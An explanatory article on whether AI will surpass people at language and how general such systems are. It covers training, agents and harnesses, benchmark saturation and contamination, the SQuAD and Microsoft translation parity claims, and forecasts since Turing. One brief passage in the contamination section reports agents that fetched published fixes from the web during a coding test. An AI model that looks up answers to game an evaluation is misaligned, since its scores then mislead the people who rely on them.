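# Whether AI will surpass people at language, and how general such systems will become

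## Language models and the two questions asked about them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason through problems. The resulting systems can translate, converse, write and summarize, and they turned out to be able to do many other things too. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, brought such models to the general public.

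Language models have revived two old questions about artificial intelligence (AI). One is whether machines will surpass people at language. The other is how general such machines will be, meaning whether mastering language makes a system intelligent in every area or leaves it strong in some and weak in others.

### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or common fragments of words, each with its own number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The fragments need not mean anything. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. In the transformer, the network design behind today's large models, a mechanism called attention lets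 each token's list take in information from earlier tokens, so if "baseball" appeared earlier, "bat" loses its association with animals. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

*SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report by AI100, a long-running study at Stanford University, includes the fragment "I really enjoyed reading your". A half-trained model might assign a probability of 0.40 to "book" as the next word, 0.20 to "article", 0.15 to "letter" and 0.001 to "bicycle", and spread the rest over the remaining vocabulary. If the training text continues with "article", the error on this token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it,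 would affect that error, and nudges all of them in the direction that reduces it. If this raises the probability of "article" to 0.22, the error falls to about 1.51. The same happens at every position in the text, always with the true preceding words as input, regardless of what the model predicted.

Over a whole body of text, training therefore looks for the parameters Θ that make this sum as large as possible, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set it out:

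L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of preceding tokens the model can take into account. To produce text, the trained model calculates probabilities in the same way, but there is no known next token to compare them with. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, say "book", adds it to the fragment, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

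Language models can be trained on vast amounts of text because nobody has to label it; each next word in the text is the answer the model must predict. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training process in unusual detail for a family of fully open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the team trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, computer code, mathematics and scientific literature. Much of that text was synthetic, meaning that other language models had written it. Languages other than English made up roughly 7% of the mixture.

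This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably respond to requests. Given a few exam questions with answers and then a new question, it may answer the new one and then generate more questions in the same format.

Developers next train the model on instructions, using many examples of requests with good responses and the same next-token objective as before. They may also have people rate the model's outputs and adjust it towards the kind that the raters preferred.

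The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For example, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters, without human demonstrations, to control a robot by writing short Python programs. In each round, the model tried 16 task instances eight times each, for a total of 128 attempts. Developers use similar training to produce "reasoning" models, which write out lengthy intermediate working before they answer.

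The order of the later training stages varies. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team did the reinforcement learning first, on five separate copies: one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when to abstain). It then merged the five into one model and trained that model on demonstrations. The team therefore built some of the model's breadth one domain at a time, which matters when judging how general such systems are.

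### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent, a system that acts and adjusts to the results, through software called a harness. The harness passes inputs to the model, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for instance, the harness gives the model the request and a list of available commands. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

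Scores for agents therefore measure the model and harness together, and the harness can change them a good deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps between harnesses of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a tenth.

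Some of the measured differences between harnesses are noise. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most such comparisons rest on a single run, although repeated runs of one unchanged setup can differ by as much as 6 points. They ran seven models in three harnesses, with repeats, and no harness led consistently. On their larger set of programming tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points, but one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A gap of a few points from a single run is therefore weak evidence, and the large gaps that persist across repeated runs tend to be specific to one pairing of model and harness.

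Tool use complicates comparison between language models and people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as versatile as a person), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that a system can then be judged more intelligent just because it has been given a new tool.

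### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, contains thousands of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. A score of 86% on it means little by itself, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the measured score of a specified group of people on the same test.

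Evaluators have to choose which people to compare an AI system with, and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers describe how they recruited their human sample and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline, on the grounds that the result would depend on the human modelers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. Any claim of human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as a stated human baseline, depends on these choices.

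Benchmarks also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which the best models score so close together, and so near the highest level observed, that the test can no longer distinguish them. The paper's index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. It is near 0 when the models are clearly separate and near 1 when they are indistinguishable.

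Suppose the five best models score between 90% and 92% on a test of 10,000 items. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, the method uses the square root of the number of items, here 100, instead of the full number. The standard error is then about 4 points, R is about 0.49 and the index is about 0.78, which falls in the "high" band. By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation. That count is sensitive to the use of the square root. With the full number of items in the formula, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although their ranking changes little.

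Saturating a test and reaching human level on it are different milestones. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, close to the estimated level of human experts, but a later OpenAI model, o1, effectively saturated the test with 91.8%. Models may saturate a test because they have learned the skill, or because the test is too short or too shallow to reveal the remaining differences between them.

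### Contamination

A model can also score high because it has memorized test items. Contamination is the leakage of these items into training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: copies of the benchmark's files on the web, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, later training data that imitates them, and deliberate inclusion. To find leaks, the *K2-Horizon* team searched for overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed 88,625 documents, most of them because they matched MMLU or its harder successor. This kind of search misses paraphrased or translated items.

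Base models tend to keep writing after they answer a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models do this and compared the output with the rest of each test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with their reference solutions and, in one case, a typo from the original. None of this text was in its input. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered the model's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66 and its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. That penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. Two of the other models lost no more than 1.5 points on average, so contamination on this scale is not universal.

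*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) is more reassuring for people who only want to rank models. It compared 47 public models on original questions and on paraphrases of them, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. By contrast, models that researchers had deliberately trained on test items gained about 19 percentage points on the original wording. The 47 models are several years old, and the ERNIE case is a recent counterexample. Even where the finding holds, it gives little reassurance about comparisons with people, because leakage that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order but can still put all of them above a human baseline.

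Agents can also find answers during the test itself. In early runs where Liu and Han allowed web access, two families of models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access.

### Why the two questions are separate

Surpassing people at language means performing one family of tasks better than they do, while generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. A system can excel by one measure and fail by the other.

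Older systems show the difference. Météo, a program from the 1970s, could only translate Canadian weather reports between English and French. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, could only play the board game Go, but it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. AI100 notes that the method used to produce AlphaGo was general, even though AlphaGo itself was not.

| | Narrow range of tasks | Wide range of tasks |
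|---|---|---|
| **Surpasses people at language** | A perfect translator that does nothing else | A system that writes and converses better than people and can also do most other work |
| **Does not surpass people at language** | AlphaGo, which plays Go and has no language | A capable robot that cooks, repairs machines and learns new jobs, but speaks badly |

The two questions could have different answers. A perfect translator with no other abilities would surpass people at language without being general, and the reverse would be true of a robot that could do many kinds of tasks but spoke badly. Neither system exists, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could build such a translator without also giving it wide knowledge of the world.

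In practice the two questions have become linked, because language turned out to be the main route to broad AI systems. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022) explains why a task as simple as guessing words can teach a model so much. Grammar, the connotations of words and facts about the world all help with the guess, so a model that gets better at guessing learns some of each. Text is also plentiful and covers most subjects that people have cared to write about, and one interface serves many tasks. Developers used to train separate models for translation and for judging the tone of a review, but a user can now describe either task to the same model in a sentence.

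That interface extends to work that is not linguistic. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, for example, a language model writes the programs that control a robot's movements. Models can learn only so much from text alone, though. In 2022 Manning judged that their understanding of the world was often very incomplete and needed other sensory data. Many of the strongest models now also take in images and sound as further kinds of token.

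## What it means for AI to surpass people at language

A system reaches human parity when it matches the human baseline. To surpass people, it has to score higher than they do, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) defined parity precisely for translation. A system reaches parity if judges' scores for its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from their scores for human translations of the same set. They add that such a system need not outperform people or avoid all errors, and that the result may not hold for other languages or subjects.

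One weakness of this definition is that parity is easier to reach in a small study than in a large one. Suppose judges prefer the human translation in 55% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, chance could easily produce that lead, so the system counts as equal. With 1,000 comparisons, the same 55% is statistically significant, so the system falls short. In a stricter test, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the real difference is smaller.

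### Four choices behind every claim

A claim that AI matches or surpasses people at language is incomplete until it specifies the task, the people, the measure, and the languages and types of text.

In a chapter for the OECD, Graham points out that researchers have usually tested language systems on one task in one domain, such as translating news from German into English. A high score applies only to that task and domain. Today's language models do many tasks, but each score still applies only to the task tested.

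Surpassing people at language could mean surpassing average speakers, working professionals or the best in the field. Graham reserves "superhuman" for systems that surpass everyone. The chapter also estimates that a person needs little language skill for open-ended conversation, average to high skill for summarizing, and a specialist's skill for translation.

Possible measures include accuracy, blind preference (which of two texts judges prefer without knowing the origin of either), the severity of errors, and cost. Hassan and colleagues observed that machine translation quality varied greatly between language pairs, subjects and genres, roughly in line with the amount of training data available.

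An invented example shows how much the choices matter. An AI system, a professional translator and an ordinary bilingual person each translate the same 1,000 sentences, with at most one error per sentence. A minor error adds 1 penalty point and a serious one adds 10.

| | Sentences without error | Minor errors | Serious errors | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 960 | 30 | 10 | 130 |
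| Professional | 940 | 58 | 2 | 78 |
| Ordinary bilingual | 830 | 150 | 20 | 350 |

The system beats the ordinary bilingual on both measures. It also beats the professional on accuracy, 96% to 94%, but loses on severity. It would win on severity too if a serious error were weighted as less than 3.5 minor ones. The system is much cheaper if nobody checks its work, but much of the saving disappears if a professional has to read every sentence to catch the ten serious errors.

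### The SQuAD reading test

In January 2018 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba announced that its software had beaten people at reading. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the company's news site, Alizila, quoted Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing on the milestone at which "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". The news spread under headlines such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Microsoft had submitted a system with a slightly higher score two days before Alibaba submitted its own.

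The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had introduced in *SQuAD*. It contains 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" in a passage about rain and snow.

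The human baseline also came from online workers. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human attempt, and used the others as the answer key. They advised the workers who supplied the extra answers to spend two minutes on every five questions, or 24 seconds on each. At the pay rate of $9 an hour, that comes to six cents a question.

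SQuAD scores answers with two measures, exact match and F1. Exact match requires the same words as an answer in the key. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the attempt's words that appear in the key) with recall (the share of the key's words that appear in the attempt). Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a worker selects "monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. The scoring ignores "the", so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that most of the human misses were of this harmless kind.

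Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 of the test, the one in the headlines, has these scores:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 82.30 | 91.22 |
| Microsoft, January 3, 2018 | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| Alibaba, January 5, 2018 | 82.44 | 88.61 |

The systems scored above the human baseline on exact match but below it on F1. Their lead on exact match was no larger than the expected sampling error on a test of roughly 10,000 questions. Their inexact answers were also worse than the human ones. An exact match earns full marks on both measures, so the difference between the exact match and F1 scores comes from partial credit on the remaining answers. Those answers earned an average F1 of about 50% for humans and 34% for Microsoft's system. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first system to pass the human F1 score to September 2018, eight months after the headlines.

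*Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced a second version of SQuAD, acknowledges that the first version's baseline probably underestimated human accuracy because it scored a single worker's answers. The new baseline used the majority answer from an average of 4.8 workers per question, and the new version also added questions that the paragraph does not answer. Systems passed the human F1 score on that version too, in March 2019, only a few months later than on the first.

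*NewsQA* (2016) used a different method to score people on SQuAD and got an F1 of 80.7, whereas SQuAD's creators had reported 90.5. A system on Stanford's leaderboard scored 81.3 in January 2017. The date when machines surpassed people on this test can therefore shift by more than a year and a half, depending on how researchers score the people.

Some of the human "errors" weren't reading errors. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". The disagreement lowered the human score. The article also quotes the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who said that SQuAD's creators had tested people to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people read.

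Before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017) tested in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* whether systems with good SQuAD scores could reliably find the right sentence. They added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. Their program altered key words in the question, made up a wrong answer and combined the two into a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. A careful reader can ignore the added sentence because it is about a different network and a different market.

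For each question, Jia and Liang first used whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the score most. The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from picking the worst result, since one group out of five is likely to make a mistake for unrelated reasons. With a single sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

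The 16 systems did not include either of the January 2018 record holders, so we can't tell from this experiment how far those two systems' scores would have fallen. But the experiment shows that systems of the period could score well by finding a sentence that shared words with the question, and that they rarely lost points for doing so on the standard test.

### Microsoft's claim of parity in translation

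In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues announced that a Microsoft system had reached parity with professional translators on news translation from Chinese into English. They used the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Bilingual online workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one translation, and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and human translations that Microsoft had commissioned for the comparison averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant.

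The human translation that came with the test set scored 62.1, significantly below the system. On the same measure, with the same raters, the system surpassed one human translation of the news and tied with another. When the team repeated the evaluation on three other samples of sentences, the commissioned human translation scored above all of Microsoft's systems each time, though never significantly. Those results meet the paper's definition of parity, but they would also fit a human lead too small to detect in each sample.

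Microsoft released its data, and two groups re-examined the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the human and machine translations side by side to professional translators. Some raters saw the Chinese and chose the translation that better conveyed its meaning. Others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. Both groups judged isolated sentences as well as whole articles (percentages are rounded):

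| What the raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, isolated sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, isolated sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead on the meaning of isolated sentences was not significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. That result held with professionals instead of online workers and direct comparisons instead of sliders, but it did not hold for whole documents, where the human lead was significant.

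Some translation errors are visible only across sentences. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while Microsoft's system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the name consistent. Raters who saw only single sentences had no way to notice the inconsistency.

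Context explains only part of the different verdict. The professionals preferred the human English even in isolated sentences, and Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. The experiment's main weakness is that the raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.13 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were paying attention, though, since they caught nearly all of the scrambled translations the researchers had planted as a check.

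Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were translations from English. This was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than original text and may be easier for a machine to translate back. Five evaluators, two of them professional translators, ranked the translations in document order, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations rated significantly higher than Microsoft's machine translations, at 1.94 to 1.20. On text originally written in English, the machine translations rated higher, at 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

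Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed the scores from Microsoft's own online workers. When they kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, those scores also significantly favored the human translations. The claim therefore failed on Microsoft's own data, even though the raters saw no added context.

The choice of judges also mattered. Professionals rated the human translations 1.05 points above the machine's, while non-experts rated them only 0.38 above, a difference that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more (0.25 against 0.13). With only two professionals and three non-experts, this is weak evidence about experts in general, but it agrees with earlier work in which online workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did.

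The human translations had faults too. One that Microsoft commissioned begins "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that inexperienced translators had produced these translations, or had lightly edited a machine's output. If they were right, Microsoft's system had matched weak professional work.

### What parity leaves open

A machine can use language as well as a person without being mistaken for one. Judges may recognize its style at once and still rate its text as highly as a person's. The Turing test measures whether judges can tell a machine from a person in conversation, so a machine could fail it by writing too well.

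A system can also be useful long before it reaches parity with people. In Microsoft's evaluation, the public versions of Microsoft Translator and Google Translate scored 56.0 and 54.1, far below the commissioned human translations, yet millions of people were using online translation at the time. Without it, someone who wants the gist of a web page would usually have no translation.

Whether AI replaces professionals depends on more than the quality of its output. A translator may also ask the client about an ambiguous passage and take responsibility for the result, and neither Microsoft's test nor the re-evaluations covered that work. Toral and colleagues expected human translators to find employment for many years. But clients may replace a translator with a worse system if it is cheap enough and its errors do them little harm.

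Parity with people does not establish understanding either. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences are a reason to be cautious about inferring understanding from a score, but what understanding requires is a separate dispute.

### Average speakers or experts

In these comparisons, people produce the work that sets the baseline and also rate the results. The arguments for using average speakers or experts differ between the two roles.

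If the claim is that AI surpasses "people", it is natural to compare it with average speakers, since most people are not professional writers or translators. Average speakers are also the right comparison for things nearly everyone does, such as holding a conversation or following speech. For translation, a comparison with professionals is more informative. Most people cannot translate Chinese at all, so a system that beats them may still be much worse than anyone who would be hired as a translator.

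Average speakers have a good claim to judge text that is meant for them. If they enjoy a machine's story as much as a novelist's, an editor's objections do not make them wrong about their enjoyment. They also cost less than professionals, so a study can afford many more of them. Läubli and colleagues paid each professional an average of $188.75 to rate 55 documents and 120 sentences.

The case for expert judges is that readers cannot detect every error that harms them. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot tell that a fluent English translation gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Experts can check it against the original and may notice subtler faults that non-experts miss. Experts still often disagree with one another, as both translation studies show, and some of the subtleties they care about may not matter to anyone else.

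Experts should therefore judge accuracy and serious errors, while the intended readers should judge enjoyment, clarity and persuasiveness.

### Bars for evidence that AI surpasses people

Toral and colleagues made four recommendations for translation tests. The source text should have been written originally in the language the system translates from. Experienced professionals should produce the human translations from scratch. Professional translators should do the judging, and they should see whole documents. Most of this applies to other language tasks too. The SQuAD case shows that the people setting the baseline also need enough time and a reason to do well.

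| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI matches average speakers at a task | A representative group does the same task with adequate time and instructions, and any shortfall in the system's score is smaller than a margin fixed in advance |
| AI matches professionals at a task | Experienced professionals set the baseline on realistic, complete texts, and suitable judges find no meaningful shortfall in quality or in serious errors |
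| AI surpasses professionals at a task | In the same comparison, the system has a statistically significant lead in quality and makes no more serious errors |
| AI surpasses the best people at a task | The system has such a lead over leading practitioners, not just over the professional average |
| AI surpasses people at language | The system has such leads over a stated group in translating, conversing, writing, reading and transcribing speech, across many languages and types of text |

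A system can meet one of these standards years before the next, and its performance on English news is weak evidence of how well it handles poetry or a language with few written texts. Cost should be compared separately, including the time people spend checking and correcting the output.

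## Forecasts of machine language ability since 1950 and how they turned out

A forecast that machines will match people at language needs to specify the task, the people they will be compared with, the measure and the type of text, just as a claim that they already match people does. It also needs a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for judging whether the forecast was right. Few of the best-known forecasts have all of these. The optimists of the 1950s expected success much too soon, while forecasters since 2016 have more often expected it too late.

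### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that was easier to test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, known as Turing tests, judges try to tell a machine from a person.

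The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is 100 too small. A machine that added instantly and correctly would give itself away, and Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to a machine that thought well but differently from a person.

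Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, which is well short of parity because guessing gives 50%.

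Turing's hardware forecast was accurate. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the memory of a good home computer in 2000. The programs took longer. The first widely reported claim of success came in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model, as the human more often than they picked the real person. Turing's date was about 14 years too early if Goostman counts, and about 25 if it does not.

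Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He proposed no way to measure this, so nobody can score the forecast.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On January 7, 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a machine that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day.

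Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes that triggered the rules. For instance, the Russian stem "ugl-" could mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the next entry. If that was the ending "-a", its code, 222, made the program choose "angle". The ending then triggered another rule, which put "of" in front, giving "of angle".

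Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence", or between 1957 and 1959. He did not define "important areas" or say how good the translations had to be.

The demonstration was a poor basis for such a forecast. The team had chosen the vocabulary, the rules and all of the more than 60 sentences. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so a larger dictionary would have allowed more sentences of the same kind. The reporters preferred the roughly 20 sentences on other subjects, but those relied on dictionary entries and codes that the team had written for them and that worked for little else. The narrow test also made the English unusually good, because the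 team needed only the equivalents that sounded right in its own sentences.

When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. In 1962, after eight years of work, they still needed people to correct the machine's output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

### Bar-Hillel's argument against automatic translation

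The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, came to believe that its main goal was an illusion. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases the argument on a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it ("The box was in the pen"), and is very happy.

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. English speakers see at once that "pen" in the story means a playpen, because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. The story does not state this fact. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right meaning, except through a special trick that would fail on the next example.

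Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, suggested that a program could determine any word's meaning by looking at enough surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine that knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

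Bar-Hillel accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none of these sentences. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a person would have to check the machine's output to make it as reliable as a qualified translator's. He therefore recommended partly automated translation, which could already have been saving translators time.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation only for the "foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific and technical text, would "never approach" that of qualified human translators.

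The 1960 forecast held for decades, and it was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world. But it rested on the mistaken assumption that people would have to write this knowledge down as entries and rules. Language models learn much of it by predicting text, and today's models handle the box and pen example easily. Much as Weaver suggested, they use the surrounding words, but they also use what they learned from trillions of other words.

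### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US government had been funding machine translation for about a decade, and three of its agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning source text into useful target text with no human translation or editing. The committee found that, by this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". It printed samples from four systems then current. One included "onion/bow" in a list of plants, and another rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable than any of these samples, and called such early results on selected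 text "deceptively encouraging".

It also cited an experiment in which people read Russian scientific documents in different English versions and took a comprehension test. The figures show how much worse they did than readers of human translations:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, machine output corrected by people | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
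| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, machine output corrected by people | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC's 1966 forecast was more modest than Bar-Hillel's. The committee thought rapid success very unlikely but did not rule it out. It quoted the researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day but said that nobody knew when.

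The committee was less accurate about demand. It saw no pressing need for machine translation, partly because the US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. It was considering scientists and government agencies, who could pay for a translation or learn some Russian. Machine translation turned out to be used most by ordinary people, to read things that nobody would have paid to translate.

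### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Each respondent saw only some of the survey's 32 milestones, so the forecasts for translation and school essays each come from 42 people, and the forecast for a bestselling book comes from 27.

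The team framed the questions in two ways. Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. According to Grace (2017), the median respondent thought 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years under one framing, and only 16 under the other. The team could not tell which framing was more accurate, so it averaged the two. It fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

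These are the resulting dates for three language milestones:

| Milestone | What the system has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Match an untrained bilingual at translating most kinds of text between widely used languages, including hard ones such as Chinese and Arabic | 2024 |
| School essay | Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 |
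| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough to make the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 |

The translation forecast looks about right. By 2024 language models were translating fluently between the most widely used languages. We can't easily be more exact, because researchers usually compare machines with professional translators and rarely with bilinguals unskilled at translation, the standard the milestone sets. The essay forecast was about three years too late, since ChatGPT could write acceptable history essays by early 2023. The forecast date for a bestseller is still far off.

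Respondents did not expect four tasks within ten years under either framing, and these have had very different outcomes.

- **The Putnam contest**, a mathematics competition for university students in North America. The forecast date for matching the best entrants was 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90.
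- **Publishable theorems.** The task was to prove, routinely and without help, theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and the date was about 2060. AI systems now prove results well above that standard. The milestone also required the system to come up with the theorems, though, and people have posed most of the problems that AI has solved so far.
- **A New York Times bestseller.** No AI-written novel is known to have made the list. The wording is also unclear, because a book can be good enough for the list and still not sell, and a famous name or a large advertising budget can put a weak book on it.
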